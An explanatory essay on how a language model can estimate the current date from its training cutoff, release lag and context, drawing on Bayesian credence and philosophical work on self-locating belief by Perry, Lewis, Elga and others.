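# How a language model should reason about today's date and about what it cannot know

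## Training cutoffs, release dates and where a model learns the date

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a large collection of existing text that ends at some date, and people then use the finished model for months or years. Governments and prices change in that time, but the model's store of facts does not, and its input often doesn't include today's date. The model therefore has to work out both what the date is and how far to trust what it learned, which may be out of date. Philosophers study the first problem under the name self-locating belief (belief about who, where or when one is). Forecasters face something like the second when they estimate the present state of an economy or an epidemic from figures that arrive weeks late, a practice called nowcasting.

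### How training fixes what a model knows

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a large set of numbers that determine which word it predicts after a given text. Training adjusts the weights, and they stop changing when the developer stops training. Every later conversation uses the same weights, whether it takes place a week or two years later.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The *Glossary* published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a model at this stage as not yet very good at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using sample dialogues and, in many cases, human rankings of alternative answers.

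Pre-training and post-training seem to teach a model different things about the year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that after pre-training alone, a model's choice of tense indicates roughly when its training text ended. It continues "In 2015 there" with "was", and uses "is" or "will" when the year is late enough. But when asked directly what year it is, the same model gives inconsistent answers. In the models the researchers followed through each stage of training, consistent answers to the direct question appeared only with post-training.

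The *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered a model's training data, as stated by its developer. Anything that happened later is a *post-cutoff event*, and the model may simply not know of it, as Anthropic warns users in a help article, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

Developers do not always mean the same thing by a cutoff. For two models it released in May 2025, Anthropic explained the date as the point up to which their knowledge was "most extensive and reliable", a weaker claim than that the training data ended there. Its newer specification pages give both a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", which can differ by months. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's comparison tables give a knowledge cutoff of February 2025, while the help article says the training data ends in July 2025. Presumably the training data contained too little text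 about those last five months for the model's knowledge of them to be reliable. Researchers have to measure how late a model's knowledge actually runs, which is called its effective cutoff.

### From cutoff to retirement

A model reaches the public some time after its training text ends, because training, post-training and safety testing all take time. The interval between the training cutoff and the release is the *release lag*. The *service life* runs from the release until nobody can use the model any longer. Anthropic publishes all the dates needed for this timeline for its own models. *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* serve as examples here, and each name is also the title of that model's specification page.

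| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Release | 9 June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Release lag, from the end of the cutoff month | 129 days | 63 days |
| Earliest retirement | 9 June 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| End of the cutoff month to earliest retirement | 494 days | 428 days |

Fable 5's training text ended four months before its first users could use it, and its last users will use it at least sixteen months after that text ended. If it answered "January 2026" whenever someone asked for the date, it would be wrong every day it was in use.

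The retirement dates in the table are the earliest possible ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to *Model deprecations*, its running list of which models remain available. Requests to a retired model fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 was due to retire no earlier than 15 October 2026 and was still active in late November. Both Fable models were also active then, although a successor, Fable 5.2, had been released. Releasing a new model does not retire the old one, so people keep using several models at once, each with its own training cutoff.

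Retired models give a better idea of how long models stay in service. If we use the date in a model's name to approximate its release date, Claude Opus 4.1 was in service for exactly a year, from August 2025 to August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for fourteen months, and Claude 3 Haiku for just over twenty-five. The gap between training cutoff and release makes a model's training data older still. Claude Opus 3 had training data up to August 2023 and was available through Anthropic's programming interface until 5 January 2026, about twenty-eight months after its cutoff. Other companies' cloud platforms set their own schedules, so the same weights may stay available there for longer.

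Release lags also vary among models with the same cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* at one point listed four current models, all with a cutoff of June 2026. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and the company's transparency pages (Anthropic, 2026) put two of the others in September and the fourth in October. Even if a model estimates its release date from its exact cutoff, the estimate could therefore be wrong by a month or more, and the time since release adds further uncertainty about today's date.

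### Where a model can find the date

A language model's weights contain no clock, so the model has no sense of how much time passes between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), a paper on whether language models register the passing of time, describes a conversation as alternating between an active state, in which the model generates text, and a standby state, in which it waits in "temporal isolation". A user's reply after ten seconds can look identical to one after ten days. While generating, a model could in theory estimate elapsed time by dividing the amount of text it has produced by its usual speed, but that would give only the length of a reply in seconds, not a calendar date.

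The date therefore has to come from outside the model, as text in the context window, which is everything the model can refer to while it writes an answer. The most dependable route is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's website and mobile apps use one to supply the current date at the start of every conversation. The prompt that Anthropic publishes for Fable 5 has a slot that software fills with the date and time. The slot is part of a sentence instructing the model to answer as a highly informed person from January 2026 would if talking to someone from the date in the slot. The prompt for Fable 5.1 has the same sentence with June 2026 instead of January.

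Users supply dates too, sometimes directly ("it's 3 March") but more often by mentioning a deadline or a birthday. They may also be mistaken or writing fiction. Documents carry dates in letterheads, log files and footnotes. A dated letter normally shows that the present is no earlier than the letter, but the letter may be old. Search results are more useful because they tend to include pages written this week, and a tool that runs computer code can read the clock of the machine it runs on. But a developer has to switch such tools on, and Anthropic notes that an organisation's administrator can disable web search.

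Often none of this is present. Developers who build a model into their own products reach it through an API, a programming interface that passes text to the model and returns its reply. Anthropic says that its updates to the system prompts of its apps do not apply to the API. If a developer sends only a question, the model receives no date and can estimate it only from its training.

In June 2025, a developer who writes as tanaikech asked Google's Gemini the same question about the date by different routes and got different answers (*importance of time information in gemini and current time handling*, 2025). The consumer app gave the correct day, Friday 6 June 2025. Through Google's developer console and a Python script, the model replied in effect that it had no built-in clock and did not know the date. Tanaikech fixed the script by having it send the current time in the system instruction.

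API calls without a date are common but not universal. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, sent OpenAI's GPT-5 only the words "current date" through the API and got back the right day, 15 August 2025. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the right day in French. OpenAI was evidently inserting the date where developers could neither see nor overwrite it, so the person who writes an API call may not know whether the model has been given the date.

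### Credence and Bayes' rule

When no one supplies the date, a model should spread its confidence over several possible dates. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a *credence*, the term Titelbaum uses in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, and express it as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The encyclopedia entry *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two norms for credences in the standard theory. First, credences in a complete set of rival possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. Second, when new evidence comes in, one must update by *conditionalization*, which means the new credence in a hypothesis equals the old credence in it conditional on the evidence.

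Suppose a model with no date in its context assigns a probability of 0.5 to the year being 2026, 0.4 to 2027 and 0.1 to 2028. If it then learned for certain that the year is not 2026, the probability of 2026 would drop to 0. The other two would keep their four-to-one ratio and rise to 0.8 and 0.2, so that they sum to 1.

Most evidence is softer than that. Say the user mentions in passing a phone whose name the model does not recognise. This could happen in any of the three years, but it becomes likelier as more phones come out after the cutoff. Let the probability of such a remark be 0.1 if the year is 2026, 0.25 if it is 2027 and 0.5 if it is 2028. Bayes' rule gives the new credence in a hypothesis H on evidence E:

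P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the old credence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the hypotheses. The products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for 2026, 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 for 2027 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for 2028, which add up to 0.2. Dividing each product by 0.2 gives new credences of 0.25 for 2026, 0.5 for 2027 and 0.25 for 2028.

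Seeing one unfamiliar phone has halved the credence in 2026 and made 2027 the best single guess, though the year is still uncertain. Different starting probabilities would have given a different result, so it matters a great deal where they come from. The arithmetic can serve as a standard for a model's answers whether or not the model has beliefs in the way a person does.

### Three questions that come apart

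What the date is, what has changed since the training cutoff, and what the answer should say about either are separate questions. They are easy to confuse because a person with a calendar and a newspaper rarely has to ask them separately.

Suppose someone opens Anthropic's app on 1 December 2026 and asks Fable 5 who governs a certain country. The system prompt gives the date, so the model can work out that ten months have passed since its training cutoff, but not whether the country has held an election in that time.

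A model can also learn of a post-cutoff event from its context. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, has a cutoff of May 2026 and could not have learned this in training. Anthropic therefore described the events in that model's system prompt, published as *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), and noted that the model "knows about them only from this notice". It added that the situation might have changed since. The notice covers only this episode, not the rest of the summer of 2026. But if a user pasted it into a bare API call, it would also give the model evidence about the date, which would be very unlikely to be earlier than July 2026.

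What to tell the user is a separate question. The boiling point of water needs no remark about cutoffs, but the name of a finance minister may well need one. Someone who asks how many years remain until 2030 wants a number, even if the model has to guess the current year to calculate it. Models can fail at each question separately. Google's Gemini 3 got the date wrong when it rejected a user's correct statement that the year was 2025. Another model might accept the date and still present last year's minister as the current one, or get both right but add so many warnings that the user gives up looking for the name.

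## Why the date is a question about one's own position in time

Self-locating beliefs differ from beliefs about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the difference with a map. Someone can draw the whole map correctly and still not know where to put the "you are here" arrow. Similarly, anyone can look up that 1 January 2027 falls on a Friday, and the answer is the same whenever they look. But whether "It is now 2027" is true depends on when someone thinks it, and they can't work that out from a calendar alone.

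### The professor and the noon meeting

The standard example involving time comes from Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. A professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and has known all morning that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up and goes. His beliefs must have changed to make him move, and the new belief is that the meeting starts *now*.

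Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls the professor's "now" essential because replacing it with another term no longer explains why he gets up. In Perry's later version of the story, a committee member named Jane tells a colleague that the meeting starts at noon, glances at her watch, and dashes off saying that it starts now. Both of her sentences seem to attribute the same thing to the same moment, but only the one with "now" explains why she dashes off. A longer description of the time can't replace "now" either. The professor might believe that the meeting starts when the bell rings, but that belief gets him out of his chair only if he also believes that the bell is ringing now.

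Perry argues that the problem remains even if we allow propositions that are true at some times and false at others, such as "The meeting is starting", which would be true at noon and false at eleven. The professor could write "My meeting starts now" on his blackboard and believe for hours that the sentence is true at noon. When noon arrives, he still believes this and still has no reason to move.

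Perry's own solution is to separate what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. The professor believes all day that the meeting begins at noon, but the state he is in when believing it changes. Thinking that the meeting will begin leads him to prepare, thinking that it is beginning leads him to walk down the hall, and thinking that it has begun leads him to apologise.

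Perry also suggests a test that carries over well to language models, a true-or-false exam for lost hikers. A hiker who knows where he is and one who doesn't will give the same answers to sentences like "Mount Tallac is higher than the Maggie Peaks", but different answers to "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me". Similarly, asking a model whether 1 March 2027 is in the past reveals something about what it takes today's date to be, while asking which weekday 1 March 2027 falls on does not. The tense test that van Adrichem and colleagues ran, in which a model had to continue "In 2015 there", also reveals something about the model's assumed date, since the right tense depends on when one is speaking.

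### What a complete history leaves out

Lewis (1979) argued in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that even total knowledge of the world can leave questions about one's own position in time open. Lewis works with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be, each with its whole past and future. He treats a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. Learning a proposition rules out the worlds in which it is false, so someone who knew every true proposition would have a single world left.

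Lewis imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, but he would not have learned another proposition, because he already knew them all. He must have lacked a different kind of knowledge.

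Lewis has a more familiar example than the gods, and it concerns time. An insomniac lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978 without keeping track of the hours. He knows which night it is and that he will spend it awake, wondering what time it is. At 3:49 he still doesn't know that it is 3:49. Lewis says that the one wondering is a momentary slice of the man, which can place the whole man correctly in history without being able to place itself.

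Suppose someone gives a language model a complete history of the years 2020 to 2035, including a log of every conversation the model will ever have. The log lists one conversation on 4 March 2027 and another on 9 October 2027. In both, the user supplies this same history and asks for the date in the same words. The history is equally true on both days, and nothing in it can show which conversation is happening now. The model could use it to recite the news of either day, but not to work out today's date.

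A complete history does settle the date, however, when the evidence fits only one moment. Lewis discusses Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads everything about the library and about himself. Lingens might work out where he is if the books convinced him that exactly one person was in the situation he saw himself in. Likewise, if a user opened with a long and peculiar message, the log would contain only one conversation beginning that way, and the model could look up its date. Evidence that fits several moments is rare for a person who has a window and remembers yesterday, but routine for a model, because a great many conversations start with a bare "hello" or the same short question.

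To represent this kind of uncertainty, Lewis uses *centred worlds*, an idea he credits to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine had considered a cat that wants to be on a roof, away from a dog. In a world with two similar cats, one on a roof and one in a dog's jaws, the cat can't simply want or fear that world. It wants to be one of the cats in it and fears being the other. A centred world is therefore a possible world together with a marked individual and time within it. Credences go to centred worlds and sum to 1, as they do in the ordinary theory. The credence that it is now time *t* is the sum over all the worlds *w* in which the marked time is *t*:

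P(it is now *t*) = Σ P(*w*, *t*), summed over *w*

Here is a small invented example. A country votes in June 2027, and if the challenger wins, she takes office at once. A model gives 0.6 to the incumbent winning and 0.4 to the challenger. It knows that the present month is either March or October 2027, gives these 0.3 and 0.7, and treats the month as independent of the result. Multiplying gives four centred worlds:

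| | It is March 2027 | It is October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent wins in June | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| The challenger wins in June | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The challenger is in office now in only one of the four cases, so the model should give that a probability of 0.28. If it learns for certain that she wins in June, the top row drops out and the probability rises to 0.7. More election news can't raise it further without information about the date. If the model instead learns only that the month is October, the probability is 0.4.

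Lewis says that decision theory needs a different set of possibilities but otherwise stays "just as before". He shows this with Lingens, an amnesiac who knows he is lost either at Stanford, where the way out is down, or in Harvard's Widener Library, where it is up. Lingens has read that there is a lost amnesiac in each. He has eight cases to weigh, which differ in who he is and which way each man walks, but they belong to only four kinds of world. A case in which he escapes and one in which he stays lost can be parts of the same world, about 3,000 miles apart.

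### Rip Van Winkle and the prisoner

Washington Irving's Rip Van Winkle falls asleep in the mountains and wakes twenty years later, thinking that one night has passed. Perry uses him to show what happens when time passes and the believer doesn't notice. Rip wakes in the same belief states he fell asleep in, including the one he would express as "I am a young man". Most of them became false while he slept.

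In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan (1989) raises a harder question about Rip Van Winkle. If I think "Today is a nice day" and want to keep that belief overnight, I normally switch to "Yesterday was a nice day". Rip makes the same switch, but his "yesterday" refers to a day he slept through. Has he lost the original belief? Gareth Evans, another philosopher of language, said that Rip has lost it and only thinks he has kept it. Kaplan found this strange, and Perry agrees with him in *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters*, arguing that beliefs are remarkably easy to retain. In *Belief Retention*, Bozickovic (2014) also holds that Rip keeps his belief, because that fine day is its only cause and Rip still thinks of it as the same day, even though he now uses the wrong word for it.

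Something similar happens to sentences in training data. An article from January 2026 may name "the current finance minister". If a model repeats this in October, "current" refers to October, which the journalist knew nothing about. A dated version, "in January 2026 the finance minister was so-and-so", stays true, but the model can form it only if it can tell when the article was written.

A model's knowledge is stale in much the same way as Rip Van Winkle's, but the two differ in ways that affect what the model should conclude. In Irving's story, Rip's foot-long beard and rusted gun are evidence that time has passed, while a model's weights show no such wear. Rip had every reason to expect that he had slept for one night, but a model that has read about how companies release models has reason to expect a gap of months at least, so assuming that no time has passed would be a worse mistake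 than Rip's. Rip could also be corrected permanently, whereas a user's correction lasts for one conversation, and the next one starts from the old weights unless the developer has supplied some record of the first.

A model also doesn't live through the gap in any form, unlike the prisoner in an example the philosopher Frank Arntzenius gave in 2003. The prisoner sits in a cell without a clock. He knows that, depending on the toss of a fair coin, a guard will either switch off the light at midnight or leave it on all night. Early in the evening he gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. At half past eleven the light is still on, but he has lost track of time and can't rule out that midnight has passed. If it has, the light must be staying on all night. He therefore gradually becomes less confident that the light will go off, although nothing has happened in the cell.

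Suppose, for example, that going by his sense of time alone, the prisoner would put the probability that it is past midnight at 1/4. Before he takes the light into account, the probability that it is past midnight and the coin called for darkness is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The burning light rules this out, leaving 7/8. The probability that it is not yet midnight and the light will still go off is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. His credence in darkness therefore falls from 1/2 to (3/8) ÷ (7/8) = 3/7, or about 0.43.

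Being unsure of the time has thus changed the prisoner's opinion about a coin, and it can change a model's opinions too. Suppose a user mentions using an online service that its owner may or may not close in July 2027. If the model thinks it might be August, the remark is some evidence that the owner kept the service open, whereas it would be no evidence about the closure if the model were sure it was May.

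The prisoner remembers six o'clock and has a rough sense of the hours since, so his uncertainty starts small and grows. A model can count only from the end of its training data, and it has no sense of the time since. If the context contains no date, it is as uncertain about the date at the start of a conversation on the day of its release as on the day before its retirement.

### Many conversations from the same weights

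Lewis's insomniac is in some ways a better match for a language model than Rip or the prisoner. His state of mind hardly changes between two and four in the morning, so if he guesses "ten to four" whenever he wonders, he is right only once that night. A model keeps the same weights for as long as it is in use, so "What is the date?" has an answer only within a particular conversation, not for the model as a whole.

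In a thought experiment by Kaplan, this sameness is exact. Twins, Castor and Pollux, grow up under identical conditions, and experimenters adjust their brains whenever the two begin to differ. Each sincerely says "My brother was born before I was." They are in the same mental state, yet Castor is right and Pollux is wrong. Kaplan adds that the same can be true of one person at different times.

This happens to people only in contrived cases, but it happens to language models all the time, since two users can send the same text to the same model seven months apart. Each possible reply then has the same probability both times, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If the model is likely to answer "March 2027" in March, it is just as likely to do so in October. A more intelligent model would have the same problem, because any way of answering that text applies to every conversation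 that begins with it. The model can at best answer in a way that does well across all the dates on which the text might arrive, which requires spreading its credence over possible dates instead of relying on a single remembered year.

We can talk about a model's beliefs without assuming that it is conscious. "Belief" can mean the credences that would make the model's answers sensible. Lewis thought that common-sense psychology defines beliefs and desires by what causes them and what they cause, and Perry classifies believers by what they are disposed to say and do. We can apply either approach to a program without deciding whether it has experiences.

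### Is self-location anything special?

Several philosophers think that Perry and Lewis made too much of their examples. These sceptics think the professor who doesn't know that it is noon is ignorant of an event's time in the ordinary way. A language model would likewise be missing the date of this conversation. Historians don't know the dates of many events, and nobody proposes a special kind of belief to account for that.

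Robert Stalnaker has worked this out in the most detail. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Stalnaker on self-location II*, Stalnaker would say that someone who wakes up wondering whether it is Monday is wondering about the thought she is having at that moment. In some possible worlds that thought occurs on a Monday, and in others on a Tuesday. She doesn't know which of these worlds she is in, so plain propositions are enough to describe what she doesn't know. Stalnaker keeps the centres only to link a believer to the worlds she considers possible, and they add no information of their own.

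Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, and separately Ofra Magidor, go further and deny that there is a distinctive puzzle. Sceptics usually treat these cases as examples of a puzzle that Gottlob Frege raised in the nineteenth century. Someone can believe that the evening star is bright without believing it of the morning star, because she doesn't realise that both are Venus. Perhaps the professor likewise doesn't realise that "noon" and "now" refer to the same moment. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone can clear up a confusion about Venus but not one about who one is or what time it is now. The reply seems right, because "It is noon now" helps only someone who reads it at noon, while "The evening star is the morning star" helps anyone who reads it at any time.

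Schwarz has two objections to Stalnaker's account. The first is that a theory that describes people's beliefs only by sets of worlds has trouble explaining why two people who agree about the world and want the same thing must sometimes act differently. For example, two people may want to meet and both know that one must turn left and the other right. The second is that the account implies that an agent with no evidence would still be certain of its own place in the world, given a specific, complete description of that world, which Schwarz thinks is plainly wrong.

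Stalnaker would have to say that the model with the complete log had an incomplete history, because the history left out whether *this* conversation is the one on 4 March or the one on 9 October. Lewis would say that the history was complete and that the model lacked something else. They agree that the model doesn't know the date and can't learn it from a log that only lists the two conversations.

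Asking for the date of "this conversation" instead of today's date doesn't remove the indexical, since "this" is one. A developer might number the conversations and tell the model that number 48,213 takes place on 9 October. The model can't use that to work out today's date until it also learns that it is in number 48,213. Perry made the same point about names. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have led him to stop only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

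Which view is right seems to make very little practical difference to a model. In the election table, Stalnaker would change the column headings to "this conversation takes place in March 2027" and "this conversation takes place in October 2027". The numbers would stay the same, and so would the 0.28 for the challenger being in office. On either view, a timestamp would help if it is up to date. If a developer types "Today is 1 December 2026" into a system prompt and forgets about it, the sentence is false the next day, and "This conversation takes place on 1 December 2026" would be false too.

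The dispute could matter more for how to divide credence among dates initially. If the date of a conversation is an ordinary unknown, one can estimate it from records of when people use such models. If it is a matter of self-location, some philosophers would add a principle, such as giving equal credence to every position that one's evidence can't tell apart, though they disagree about which principle to add, as they do over the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Someone who accepted the equal-credence principle would still want the usage records. If nine in ten of the conversations that open with a given message take place in the model's first year of service, equal credence over those conversations gives that year 0.9, the same as the estimate from the records.

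## Spreading belief evenly over possible dates

A model can't look up how many conversations it had each month, as its developer can, so it needs a rule for dividing its credence among conversations that look the same to it. The obvious candidate is to give each one equal credence, which philosophers call an indifference principle. Adam Elga's 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* defends a restricted version.

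### Dr Evil and his duplicate

In Elga's thought experiment, Dr Evil is in his battlestation, about to destroy the Earth, when a message arrives from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the battlestation, where its experiences match his exactly, including reading this message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture it. Dr Evil knows that the Force never lies. Elga argues that he should surrender, because he should now be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil.

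Another of Elga's examples is closer to a language model's position. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. He knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes, he should give each time a credence of 1/2. Having no memory of an earlier waking is not evidence that it is one o'clock, because he would have no such memory at two either.

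Elga calls two centred worlds *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals are in states that feel exactly alike from the inside, apparent memories included. His principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. It is restricted to a single possible world because otherwise you would have to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat in some other possible world as to being who you think you are, which Elga calls absurd. So if we suppose a particular history of a model's use, we can use the principle to divide credence among the model's conversations, but not to determine which history is the real one.

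Elga is not entirely happy with his conclusion, because it could make the fate of the Earth depend on who makes more brains in vats, which seems wrong. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of these brains, all in his own state of mind and all due for torture if they *did* surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of its own, and Dr Evil with millions.

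### The argument from a coin toss

Elga's defence of the principle begins with a man called Al, who knows that researchers will duplicate him while he sleeps and that he and the duplicate will wake in states neither can tell apart. Elga wants to show that when Al wakes, his credence that he is Al should be 1/2.

To do this he adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and duplicate Al whatever the result, so the toss shouldn't affect how confident he is of being Al. He now has four possibilities to weigh, and Elga places three constraints on his credences:

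- His credence in heads is 10%, because he knows the chance and has learned nothing about the result.
- Supposing that he is Al, his credence in heads is still 10%, because the researchers do the same thing on heads as on tails.
- Supposing that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails, his credence in heads is again 10%.

Only one set of credences satisfies all three:

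| | I am Al | I am the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Each of the two tails cases must be nine times as likely as the case in which he is Al and the coin landed heads, so the tails cases are equally likely. Tails has a total probability of 0.9, so each gets 0.45. Heads and Al gets a ninth of that, 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for heads and the duplicate. Both columns therefore add up to 0.5.

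The either-or constraint is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other in a coma. Whoever wakes is then in exactly the either-or situation. Elga says that waking gives him no information about the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%. Remembering being Al doesn't justify concluding that he is Al and that the coin landed heads, because whoever woke would reason the same way, and nine times in ten he would be the duplicate.

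*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo 2021) argues that this step is circular. Suppose Al starts 90% confident that he is Al. The probability that he is Al and the coin landed heads is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that he is the duplicate and it landed tails is 0.1 × 0.9, also 0.09. When he learns that one of these is true, his credence in heads rises from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he started 50% confident that he was Al, which is what Elga set out to prove.

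Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that the either-or constraint could serve as a premise without a defence, if people find it plausible independently of the principle. They don't find it independently plausible, but they still think that equal credence is a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either possibility. That verdict seems fair, and a model needs only a reasonable default here.

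### Weatherson's objections

One of the objections Weatherson raised in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), though he didn't consider it decisive, concerns the nature of evidence. Externalists hold that a person looking at her hands has evidence that a brain in a vat lacks, even if the two have identical experiences, so they don't think identical experiences are enough for equal credence in being either one. In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes answers by restating the principle to cover whichever positions within a world are compatible with one's evidence, which leaves open what counts as evidence. Externalism would hardly help a language model, because the model gets information about the date only through the text.

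The other minor objection involves a student called Dakota and 999 duplicates, who sit in a thousand cells whose wall colours change gradually from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart, so Dakota should apparently give each cell the same credence as its neighbours, and therefore give all the cells equal credence, although she can see that her own walls are not red. Weatherson himself suggests fixing this by counting two positions as similar only if they are indistinguishable from all the same positions. The problem doesn't arise with text, because two messages either match character for character or they don't.

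Spreading belief evenly is harder when there are infinitely many possibilities. Dr Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and numbers them. If Morgan gives every number the same credence, it has to be 0, because any positive credence, repeated often enough, would add up to more than 1. But she is certain that she has some number, so her credences violate countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of a list of mutually exclusive possibilities equals the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the list is endless. Weatherson would rather give up the indifference principle than the axiom. Builes would rather give up the axiom, but he also offers a version of the principle for worlds with only finitely many possible positions, which avoids Morgan's problem.

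Weatherson's main complaint is that the principle confuses risk with uncertainty. Someone betting on a roulette wheel faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reasons for a particular probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes contrasted this with the price of copper in twenty years, for which he thought there was no basis for calculating a probability. Weatherson counts O'Leary's question about the time as uncertainty too. He thinks we shouldn't be able to turn ignorance into a number and then act on it. He would represent O'Leary's opinion by a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8 for each of the two times, which treats them alike without giving either exactly 1/2.

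Weatherson also uses this idea against Elga's coma case. Suppose Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears that he has won. She now knows that the number on the die matches the winning horse. Weatherson thinks her opinion about the die, previously a clear 1/6 for each number, becomes as vague as her opinion about the race. Similarly, when Al wakes and learns that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads, his 10% probability for heads may become a range.

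Builes objects that ranges are arbitrary too, since nothing favours 0.2 to 0.8 over 0.3 to 0.7. The only range that isn't arbitrary is 0 to 1, but someone with that range for being in the first of two identical rooms would not count as more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that she is in that room. He also argues directly for equal credence. If she leans towards being in the first room, so does her duplicate in the other room, since they have the same evidence. Suppose that someone is about to torture whoever is in the second room. Each then thinks that she is probably safe and the other probably isn't, although neither has any information that the other lacks.

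Weatherson's complaint applies less to a model that knows how people use models. If it has learned that use typically peaks soon after release and then declines, it has reasons for particular probabilities, much as the roulette player does. Any exact figure will be partly made up if the model knows nothing about how long models stay in service, and it may be more honest for it to give a range.

### Counting conversations instead of days

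It's tempting to apply the principle to dates by giving every day in a model's service life an equal chance. But the positions a model can't tell apart are conversations, and some days have many more of them than others. If *n*(*d*) is the number of conversations on day *d* that open with the text the model is looking at, then within one possible history

P(it is day *d*) = *n*(*d*) / Σ *n*(*k*), summed over all days *k*

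Suppose a model is in service for a year. It has 90 million conversations a month for the first six months and 10 million a month after its successor comes out, and any given opening message appears in the same share of conversations in both periods. Treating each day as equally likely gives a 50% chance that the successor is already out, while treating each conversation as equally likely gives 10%. The two rules agree only when use is constant, and here a model that used the daily rule would badly overestimate how late it is.

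The same difference arises in an example from Builes. At one time there is one room with one person in it, and later there are two rooms with one person in each. All three people are duplicates. Giving each person equal credence makes the probability of the later time 2/3, while giving each time equal credence makes it 1/2. Builes thinks the answer depends on the metaphysics of time. If past, present and future are equally real, all three people belong to one world and deserve equal credence. If only the present exists, people at different times never belong to the same world, and the principle gives no way to compare them. A model's developer can avoid the metaphysics by asking which rule gives the right date more often. Over many conversations, that is the rule that gives each conversation equal weight.

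What counts as "evenly" can thus depend on the unit. This is an old problem for indifference principles. In its best-known form, Bertrand's paradox, equally natural ways of drawing a random chord of a circle give different probabilities for the chord's length. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, uses similar considerations to argue that indifference about one's own position is not a principle of rationality that we can know in advance of experience. Elga's restriction helps by fixing the unit as an individual at a particular time, so a model answering an opening message has one position per conversation.

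### Why there has to be an end

A model that knows its training cutoff but not when people will stop using it can't give every later day the same probability, because there is no last day. If each day gets a probability of one in a million, the first million days add up to 1 and the next day takes the total above 1. Any other positive probability also takes the total above 1 after enough days, and if each day gets 0, the total is 0. In mathematical terms, a uniform distribution over an endless series of days can't be normalised, meaning scaled to sum to 1.

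This is Morgan's problem with days instead of duplicates. Giving up countable additivity would make the even spread formally possible, but the model would still give every finite stretch of days a credence of 0. It would therefore be certain that today is later than 2030, 2100 and any other date one could name.

Adding a last possible day lets the credences sum to 1, but then the answer depends almost entirely on the day chosen. An even spread over the ten years after the cutoff gives an average date five years after it, while an even spread over a century gives an average of fifty years. It is better to let the credence decline over time. Suppose a model gets the same amount of use in every month it is in service, and after each month its developer has a 5% chance of retiring it. If we weight each month by the chance that the model is still in service, month *k* gets 0.05 × 0.95^(*k*−1).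 These credences sum to 1 even though the series never ends, and just over half of the total falls in the first fourteen months.

### Gott and the Berlin Wall

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule in *Nature* for predicting how much longer something will last, seemingly without any information about how long such things usually last. Caves's *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* quotes Gott's account of how he came up with it at the Berlin Wall in 1969. If there was nothing special about the moment of his visit, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott gave it a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and twenty-four more years, and it came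 down twenty years later.

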